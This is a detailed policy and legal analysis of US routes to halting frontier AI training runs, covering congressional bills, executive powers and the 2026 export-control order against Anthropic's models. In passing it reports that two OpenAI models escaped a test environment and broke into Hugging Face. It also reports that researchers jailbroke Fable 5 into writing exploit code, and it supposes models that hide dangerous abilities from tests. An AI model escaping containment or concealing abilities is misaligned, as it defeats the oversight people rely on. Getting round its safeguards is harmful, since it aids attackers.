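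| | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million a year from such models | None |
| Condition for government action | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred | None, since testing is compulsory |
| Power to stop training | Yes | No | No |
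| Time limit | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None stated | Programme ends after 7 years |
| Daily penalty | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million for defying an order | At least $1 million |

The Kill Switch Act's cost threshold equals about 4.3×10^25 operations at the median rental price, so it would cover some models that the FRONTIER Act would not. Its revenue test would exempt a well-funded laboratory that had trained a huge model but sold nothing. The actions it lists, such as cutting off users and stopping the model from answering requests, all apply to a model already in use. Because an order "may include" these actions, the secretary might claim that it could also include a halt to training, but a judge would be unlikely to infer so large a power from that phrase.

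The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident that prompted it. According to Anadolu Agency, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This happened during an evaluation, and the bill generally excludes structured testing. A company would have to obey an order before appealing it. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could then go to the appeals court in Washington.

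Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers to take part in the tests, but their models would not have to pass, which makes the bill weaker than it sounds. A company could still release a model that did badly and use it in-house throughout. The duty to take part would begin once a company took steps to start a training run, so officials might at least learn of runs early. The Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan within 360 days for permanent oversight, possibly including licensing. It would also have to develop options, possibly including nationalisation, for preventing superintelligence.

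### Amodei's proposal to block training

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) goes further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), his fifth principle would let the government block training or use when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. Officials would not have to find that a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but if these limits applied to every company, the result would be close to a pause that lasted until safety and security caught up. The effect would depend on where Congress or an agency set the limits.

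In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported on a confidential draft bill from the company that used a harm test close to the FRONTIER Act's. By the end of November, Amodei wanted the power to cover training too.

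He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even if training took no time, the wait would limit a company to about four to six rounds of models building better models each year. It would not forbid any training run, and a company could start the next one at once with help from older models. Enforcing the wait would require someone inside the company to watch how staff used the new model, and Amodei also wants evaluators with the same access as employees. Anthropic already voluntarily waits 14 days, except for safety work.

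David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports his argument that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs while makers of many small custom models could not. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost.

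Sacks is right that compulsory testing and audits cost money whether or not a model is dangerous. The exemptions Amodei mentions would answer most of this objection if Congress drafted them well. The FRONTIER Act is poorly drafted in this respect because it counts the operations used in the original training run, so a small firm that fine-tuned an open model already above 10^26 operations might become a frontier developer with reporting duties. A rule like the EU's one-third test would exempt such a firm from those duties.

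The charge applies less to stop orders, because a company need not spend anything until it receives one, and the recipient is most likely to be a leading developer. Favouritism is the greater danger, because a secretary could halt one company's run while its rivals carried on. A 45-day delay matters when the leading American laboratories are often only a few months apart. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against the officials who would hold this power. The FRONTIER Act has some safeguards, including notice to Congress within three days, but the secretary would not have to publish a provisional order.

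### Whether stop orders could add up to a ban

A secretary could try to end frontier training by serving an order on every large developer. Stopping six companies for a year would require a provisional order, a final order and three renewals for each, with 24 written findings in all. Each final order or renewal would give the company a new chance to sue. The secretary could not avoid this work by repeating provisional orders, because a second one against the same or similar activity needs materially different facts. A seventh company could start a run in the meantime and continue until it received its own order.

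Making the required findings would be harder for the secretary than completing the paperwork. An order has to name the developer and the model and describe, with reasonable particularity, the conduct that creates the risk. A finding that large runs are unpredictable would apply equally to every company, so a judge would probably consider it inadequate, especially if one company had better security or test results than the others. The broad reading of "present" risk would help the secretary with timing, but the secretary would still need evidence about each model.

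Judges would also be suspicious of a secretary who used Section 8 to ban frontier training indefinitely. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a nationwide halt to evictions that health officials had based on an old disease-control statute. The Court said Congress would have to speak clearly to give an agency such vast economic power, a principle that forms part of the major questions doctrine. Section 8 does clearly authorise halting training, whereas the disease statute did not clearly authorise halting evictions. But an indefinite ban would turn a power over individual emergencies into a general policy, and developers who challenged it would probably win.

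The secretary could, however, suspend training at many companies at once if they shared the same fault. Suppose one laboratory discovered that a common training method produced models that could hide dangerous abilities from every available test. The secretary could make a separate, well-supported finding against each company using the method, and suspend its training only until it adopted a specified safeguard. Almost all frontier training might stop for a few months. The orders would be lawful because evidence supported each one, and each would have to end once the company fixed the problem.

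For people who want a ban because nobody can show in advance which run will be disastrous, stop orders are a poor substitute. They leave the burden of proof with the government, and a secretary could choose not to issue one.

### Status in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the Senate's testing bill (S. 2938) all appear to be still in committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists H.R. 9925 as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records no later action. Any of the three that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse.

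Stop orders have better prospects in the next Congress than a flat ban. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republicans to get past a filibuster. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, although he is less sure of this than of support for tighter export controls. Sponsors could also attach a stop-order power to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as a government funding bill, which would be harder for Trump to veto.

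## Banning training by executive order

A US president could quickly sign an order against large training runs without going through Congress. But the order would need a legal basis to bind private developers, and no current statute clearly provides one for training runs in general. Existing laws let a president demand information about large runs, stop some that involve foreigners, and put pressure on companies that sell to the government. Courts would probably strike down an order that banned all runs above 10^26 operations, although it might stay in force for months first.

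### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer than any other to regulating training itself. Section 4.2 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes. Companies also had to report any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second, about the theoretical peak of 100,000 H100 chips.

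Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents steer industry towards military needs. The Act lets the president require reports and inspect premises when "necessary or appropriate" to administer it. It also lets the president gather information to study whether American industry can support national defence.

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) argues that Biden read the Defense Production Act too broadly. Information the government requires under the Act has to serve the Act's purposes, chiefly the supply of goods for defence, but Biden's order also addressed fraud, bias and lost jobs. Earlier presidents had used the Act for shortages of physical goods, such as ventilators, and AI was not in short supply.

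These objections are stronger against the order's general aims than against the reporting duty. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so officials had a fair reason to ask about models that might help someone attack a power grid. The Act also doesn't require a shortage before officials can study an industry. The duty was probably lawful, but no court appears to have ruled on it before President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Even if the duty was lawful, the power to require reports on training runs doesn't include the power to ban them.

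### Priorities and allocations

Title I of the Defense Production Act is a stronger basis for an order. It lets the president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before any other. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Chips are materials and data centres are facilities, so AI developers fall within both powers.

A priority order could displace a training run, but the government would have to pay for whatever replaced it. If the Pentagon demanded a year's use of 100,000 H100s, the developer would have to put its own run aside, and the government would owe it about $3 billion at the median rental price. Officials would also need a defence use for all that computing. Banning training this way would be extremely expensive, because the government would have to do the same at every large cluster in the country.

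The allocation power looks more promising, because the president can set conditions on how people use scarce resources. In October 1950 the National Production Authority, a wartime agency, forbade the construction of bowling alleys, dance halls and other places of amusement to save building materials for defence. A president could similarly try to reserve scarce chips and forbid their use in large training runs.

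Congress narrowed the power in 1953. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must now find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the market. A severe chip shortage might justify these findings, but fear of what a model might do would not, because halting a dangerous run wouldn't give the armed forces anything they lack. Congress also let the Act's power to requisition property expire that year, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so a president cannot use the Act to seize a data centre.

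All these powers could expire within days, because a stopgap law (Congressional Record, 2026) extended the Act only to December 11, 2026. If Congress does not extend it again by then, the information power behind Biden's reporting duty will lapse too. The Act last lapsed in October and November 2025.

The main bill to renew the Defense Production Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act until September 2031 but limit the priorities power to formally declared emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no Senate version by mid-August. A president who wanted to use the Act against training runs would therefore do better with another short extension than with this bill.

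### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) has the broadest wording of any law a president might use to ban training. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then "prevent or prohibit" almost any use of, or dealing in, property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

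The foreign-interest requirement excludes most of the training runs a ban would target. An American company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas, with its own money, involves no obvious foreign interest. Courts have sometimes read the requirement broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because foreigners stood to benefit from them. The government could make the same argument about developers with foreign investors, which include several of the largest. But shareholders don't normally own a company's equipment, and if a few foreign shares were enough, IEEPA would cover nearly every large company in the United States.

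IEEPA is a much better basis for regulating foreign developers who rent American chips. Biden's order used it this way, directing the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. A president could probably go further and forbid the rentals. That would ban training for those customers, but not for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

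Congress has also barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", such as films and publications. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that an AI model and its outputs arguably qualify too, and one company has made this argument in court. The exemption could protect a developer who sends weights abroad or buys foreign training data. It would be little help against a ban on the computation itself, because running computations in an American data centre is not an import or export.

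### Wartime control of communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close any facility for wire communication and remove its equipment, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress added this power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

A data centre's fibre links to the outside world fit the clause fairly well. The computers are a harder case. A lawyer could argue that they also fit because the thousands of chips in a training run constantly exchange signals by cable, but a judge would probably answer that Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs. Cutting the outside links would disconnect the company's customers and stop a run spread over several sites, but not a run in a single building where the data was already on the disks.

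The section's radio clause requires only a national emergency, but it applies only to radio stations and to devices that could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away, so it does not cover AI chips.

The penalties for disobeying an order under these laws differ greatly.

| Power | What the president must establish | Longest ordinary prison term | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, reports | The information serves the Act or a study of defence industry | 1 year | December 11, 2026 |
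| Defense Production Act, control of a civilian market | A scarce and critical material that defence needs | 1 year | December 11, 2026 |
| IEEPA | An emergency with a foreign source, and a foreign interest in the property | 20 years | None, but the president must renew the emergency each year |
| Communications Act, wire facilities | War or a threat of war | 1 year | Six months after the war or threat ends |

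Of these laws, only IEEPA has a penalty comparable to the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but it is also the least suited to banning a domestic training run. A president cannot create a comparable penalty by executive order, because only Congress can create a crime.

### How courts would treat a ban at 10^26 operations

Suppose a president issues an order forbidding anyone in the United States to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The president cites all of these statutes, along with the constitutional role of commander in chief, and directs the secretary of commerce to enforce the order. Developers would sue the secretary within days.

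Companies challenging an executive order that banned training could cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting production. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power, even as commander in chief. Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which courts now treat as the standard test, said that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

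The government would argue that Congress has been silent about training runs. Developers would reply that Congress has legislated in detail on the president's power over private industry and set conditions that the order does not meet, such as IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement. The developers' argument is stronger. Truman's lawyers complained that the seizure procedure then in the Defense Production Act was too cumbersome for the crisis, and the Supreme Court still ruled against him. A president who found today's statutory conditions inconvenient would be in much the same position.

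Developers would also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions this large. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied it to stop the EPA from using a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. A training ban would look similar because the statutes date from 1934, 1950 and 1977, no president has used any of them to forbid a kind of computation, and the ban would disrupt an industry in which one company can spend billions of dollars a quarter.

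In January 2025 it was still uncertain whether the doctrine applied to a president's own orders, and Mehra wrote only that such an extension was "not inconceivable". *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) brought the Court closer to an answer. Trump had imposed tariffs under IEEPA, which lets presidents "regulate" importation, and on February 20 the Court held 6 to 3 that this wording did not authorise them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the words "cannot bear such weight", according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). He also noted that the statute never mentions tariffs and that no earlier president had found such a power in it.

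Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Chief Justice Roberts's tariff opinion that applied the major questions doctrine. In it, Roberts rejected any exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes or foreign affairs (quoted in Reason, 2026). Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but did not join the part on major questions. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

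The case for applying the major questions doctrine may be tenuous for tariffs, but it is stronger for a training ban, which is a more domestic matter. The three dissenters in *Learning Resources* resisted applying the doctrine to a power over foreign trade, yet all three had joined the majority in *West Virginia*. A ban on computation in Texas resembles the power station rule in that case more than a tax on imports, so developers could well keep the votes of the six justices who ruled against the tariffs and win over some of the dissenters. The government would have one argument that it lacked in the tariff case, because IEEPA does contain the word "prohibit". But the order would still fail, because that word applies only to property with a foreign interest.

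Mehra suggests that presidents get more deference when they frame an order as a response to foreign threats, and cites the Supreme Court's 2018 decision to uphold Trump's restrictions on travel from certain countries. This framing might save a narrow order against runs whose weights a foreign government was about to steal, but it would not make every run above 10^26 operations a matter of foreign policy.

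Even an unlawful order can stay in force for some time. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after he seized the steel mills. Trump's tariffs lasted about a year because the lower courts paused their own rulings while the government appealed, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. The government collected more than $200 billion in the meantime. If judges treated a training ban the same way, the president could halt training for a long time with an invalid order. They would probably allow less time, though, because the government can refund a tariff but can't make up for a year of lost development.

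### Pressure through contracts and grants

Presidents have more freedom over how the government spends its own money. A president could order agencies to stop buying AI from any company that trains models using more than 10^26 operations. Procurement law requires such policies to serve economy and efficiency in government purchasing, and courts enforce this requirement, as when several appeals courts blocked Biden's order that federal contractors have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. Refusing to buy the best available models would be hard to defend as economical.

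The money at stake is also small for the industry. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, less than the rental cost of one run of 10^26 operations at median prices. A boycott would hurt more if it extended to the many other companies that work for the government. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 already lets agencies drop AI suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. A later president with a different policy could use the same power against large runs.

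A closer precedent is the Obama administration's October 2014 pause on new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until officials finished a review process in December 2017, and it did not bind privately funded laboratories. A similar pause for AI would cover federal supercomputers and university grants, but these are seldom used for training runs anywhere near 10^26 operations, and the leading companies pay for their own runs.

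The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements, under government supervision, that help national defence. This part of the Act does not expire in December. Rival developers who agree to hold back their products risk such suits. A president who persuaded them to adopt common limits on training, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, might be able to remove that risk. The government would have to explain how slower training helps national defence, and any company could refuse to join.

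### The "supply chain risk" designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used procurement law far more aggressively. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On March 3 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic estimates the lost business at billions of dollars.

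Officials used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts have split over them. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation made under a law that applies only to sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

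The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on September 25, ruling 2 to 1 against Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product the government uses. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was worried about foreign saboteurs, not an American company that openly builds limits into its product.

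On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December. Until it rules, the 2018 law's restrictions remain in force and defence contractors have to comply with them.

None of this stops Anthropic from training a model of any size. The 2018 law would also be a poor basis for a compute threshold. Officials have to identify a risk to a product that the government uses, and the number of operations used to train a model is weak evidence of whether anyone has tampered with it. The designation is more useful to a president as a threat. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Henderson's warning that a contractor must now accept the secretary's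 demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". A president could demand a pause in the same way, and a company with many defence customers might agree before anyone challenged the demand in court.

### Voluntary review and Trump's claim about existing powers

Trump's own order on frontier models relies on voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, tells the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their hacking abilities, with no compute threshold. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order sets no consequences for developers who decline, which leaves agencies room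 to reward those who take part.

Section 3(c) of the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) bars reading its review scheme as authorising mandatory licensing of new models. The clause covers development as well as release, so a training ban could not be based on this order. The clause does not affect powers under other laws.

Even voluntary review nearly failed. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days for review, and Trump called off the signing in May about three hours before the ceremony. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), David Sacks had called Trump that morning, reportedly concerned that voluntary review could turn into licensing. They conclude that voluntary measures are the most this administration will accept.

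Trump nevertheless holds that the government already has all the power it needs. On September 14, arguing against new AI laws, he wrote that it has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, MeriTalk reported. He is partly right. Fraud and hacking laws apply to people who use AI to break into computers, and ten days after signing Executive Order 14409 the administration used export law to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. But criminal law mostly punishes what people do with a model, and export law restricts who may receive it. Neither gives a president general authority to stop an American company from training a model for its own use in the United States.

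Trump describes something closer to bargaining power, which depends on companies' fear of what officials might do next. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, criticised the White House for "secret, arbitrary processes and vague threats of retaliation". A pause obtained through such pressure would have no published threshold, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was complying.

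### How easily a successor can revoke an order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in the same document as dozens of Biden's other orders. Any new president could revoke a training ban imposed by executive order in the same way. A developer who expected this could buy chips, prepare data and test its methods on smaller runs during the ban, then start the large run as soon as the new president revoked the order.

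Regulations last longer than executive orders because an agency that wants to repeal one normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court will accept. Biden's Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reporting duty routine, but had not finalized it when he left office, so Trump had no final rule to repeal. A president who wanted a lasting ban would have to start the regulation early in the term, and would still need a statute that authorized it.

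## The 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all users worldwide. The department did this without a new statute, a published rule or a court case. It lifted the restriction 18 days later, before any court had decided whether it was lawful. The law the department used governs exports, so it could obstruct some training runs but can't support a general ban.

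### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released the two models, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff, and gave no details of the security concern. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

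Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot. Export law allows civil penalties of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If each foreign user counted as a violation, a thousand could have cost the company $300 million. Within hours, the company disabled both models for all customers.

The dispute began after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts David Sacks's description of the government's side, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls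 as a last resort.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers.

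*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains why this matters beyond one jailbreak. A government can restrict a model because it lets attackers do more than they already could, or because it has a dangerous ability, even if other models have the same ability. The second approach covers far more models, since nearly every frontier model can do something sensitive. There is a serious case for it, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. The Commerce Department never said which approach it was using.

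On June 26 Lutnick let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Quartz (2026). This also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The department withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to its most capable models, and computing power for testing them. In his letter, Lutnick linked lifting the restrictions to commitments of this kind, according to DW.

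### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit without a ruling

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on June 18 with 12 questions. Rep. Liccardo's office published them in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the restriction. Two of the four members, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

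At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

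Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and The Next Web (2026) reports that it also planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) explains that Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, once access returned. The government could end a similar case the same way, by withdrawing the order before a judge rules.

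### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. For most items, the bureau publishes a list that exporters use to check whether they need a licence for a given product and country.

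The Act lets the bureau send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately and with immediate effect that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issued broader public rules. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, whereas those letters concerned specific buyers.

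Lutnick cited two provisions, and both fit the order awkwardly. One lets the department impose interim controls, including by letter, on emerging technology that is essential to national security. But the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021), applies this power to technology that officials have identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Kessler said that there had been no interagency review and that a letter did not require one. The department could argue that interim controls would be pointless if it had to wait for comments, but this conflicts with the text, in which "interim" describes the controls and not the identification of the technology. Officials must also consider the countries and users involved when setting the level of control, which is hard to reconcile with treating a Canadian paralegal like a Chinese intelligence officer.

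The other provision, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets the department issue a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries. The use must involve developing, operating or maintaining weapons or other military items. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department some factual basis for finding a risk, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground.

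Congress made such letters hard to challenge by exempting decisions under the Act from the statute that people normally use to sue agencies. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that they misjudged the evidence.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Act defines an export as either sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee, so the term includes an engineer on a temporary work visa.

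A person who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, while the weights stay on the servers. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 it treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make handing over object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model through its answers should make providing those answers a release.

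The Harvard Law Review suggests that the department might have replied that the risk of such copying (distillation) makes access equivalent to a release. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities by asking them huge numbers of questions.

A better argument is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and under *Release*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a written exchange of technology with a foreign person is a release. If a model writes instructions for using a controlled hacking tool, the user has clearly received them. Rozenshtein thinks this argument could cover some outputs, and that if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those outputs, the department could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution.

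This would be a reasonable defence of an order about hacking instructions, but Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not identify the controlled items that their answers might help someone use. The department would also have to show that the filters were bad enough to justify cutting off people who used the models for harmless tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet. A court would probably have ruled against the letter as it applied to ordinary users, although judges are cautious about overruling officials on national security.

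Legion also argued that models and their outputs are "informational materials", which IEEPA exempts from some controls. The Export Control Reform Act incorporates this exemption by cross-reference, both generally and in the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited, so Legion could make this argument under export law too. The Harvard Law Review, however, describes the export regulations as lacking the exemption. The exemption has its own security exceptions, and no court appears to have applied it to an AI model.

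### Applying export law to a training run

Training differs from access because the people running it handle the weights directly. Whether export law applies to training depends on where the weights go and who works on them.

| Activity | Is it an export? | What an "is informed" letter could do |
|---|---|---|
| A company copies weights to a data centre in Norway | Yes | Require a licence for the transfer |
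| An engineer on a work visa in California handles the weights | Probably, as a deemed export | Take the engineer off the project |
| A customer abroad uses the finished model online | Disputed | Cut off the customer, if the letter survives in court |
| US citizens train a model in Texas for in-house use | No | Nothing |

The first row is the most secure. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but a later government could issue a similar one. A licence requirement could also affect a run in an overseas data centre, since an American developer would normally have to send its training code there. But the export regulations do not cover published software, so they would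 not apply to weights that a developer had already put online for anyone to download.

Suppose 40 engineers in Texas are working on a run of 5×10^26 operations, and 15 of them are foreign nationals on visas. A letter naming the half-trained model would force those 15 to stop handling its weights until the department granted licences. The other 25 could carry on, and a company with enough American staff could finish the model, though losing so many specialists might delay the run by months. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

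Comparing the weights to object code would help the department in a First Amendment case but hurt it in a deemed-export case, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Its lawyers would have to argue that weights are technology for export purposes even if they work much like object code. That argument is plausible but untested.

None of this applies to American citizens who train a model in the United States and keep it there. The Act defines an "in-country transfer" as a change of user or use within a foreign country, so the term does not cover domestic training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that nearly all items in the United States are "subject to" the regulations, but that this alone does not mean anyone needs a licence. If a letter forbade a purely domestic run, there would therefore be no export to license.

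One part of the Act extends beyond exports. Americans need a licence for activities that "may support" the development of missiles or of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the secretary can inform a particular company that it needs one. The secretary must refuse the licence if the activity would make a material contribution to such a weapon. An official who read this provision broadly might send such a notice to a developer whose next model seemed likely to help people make biological weapons. That would be the closest export law comes to an order to stop training.

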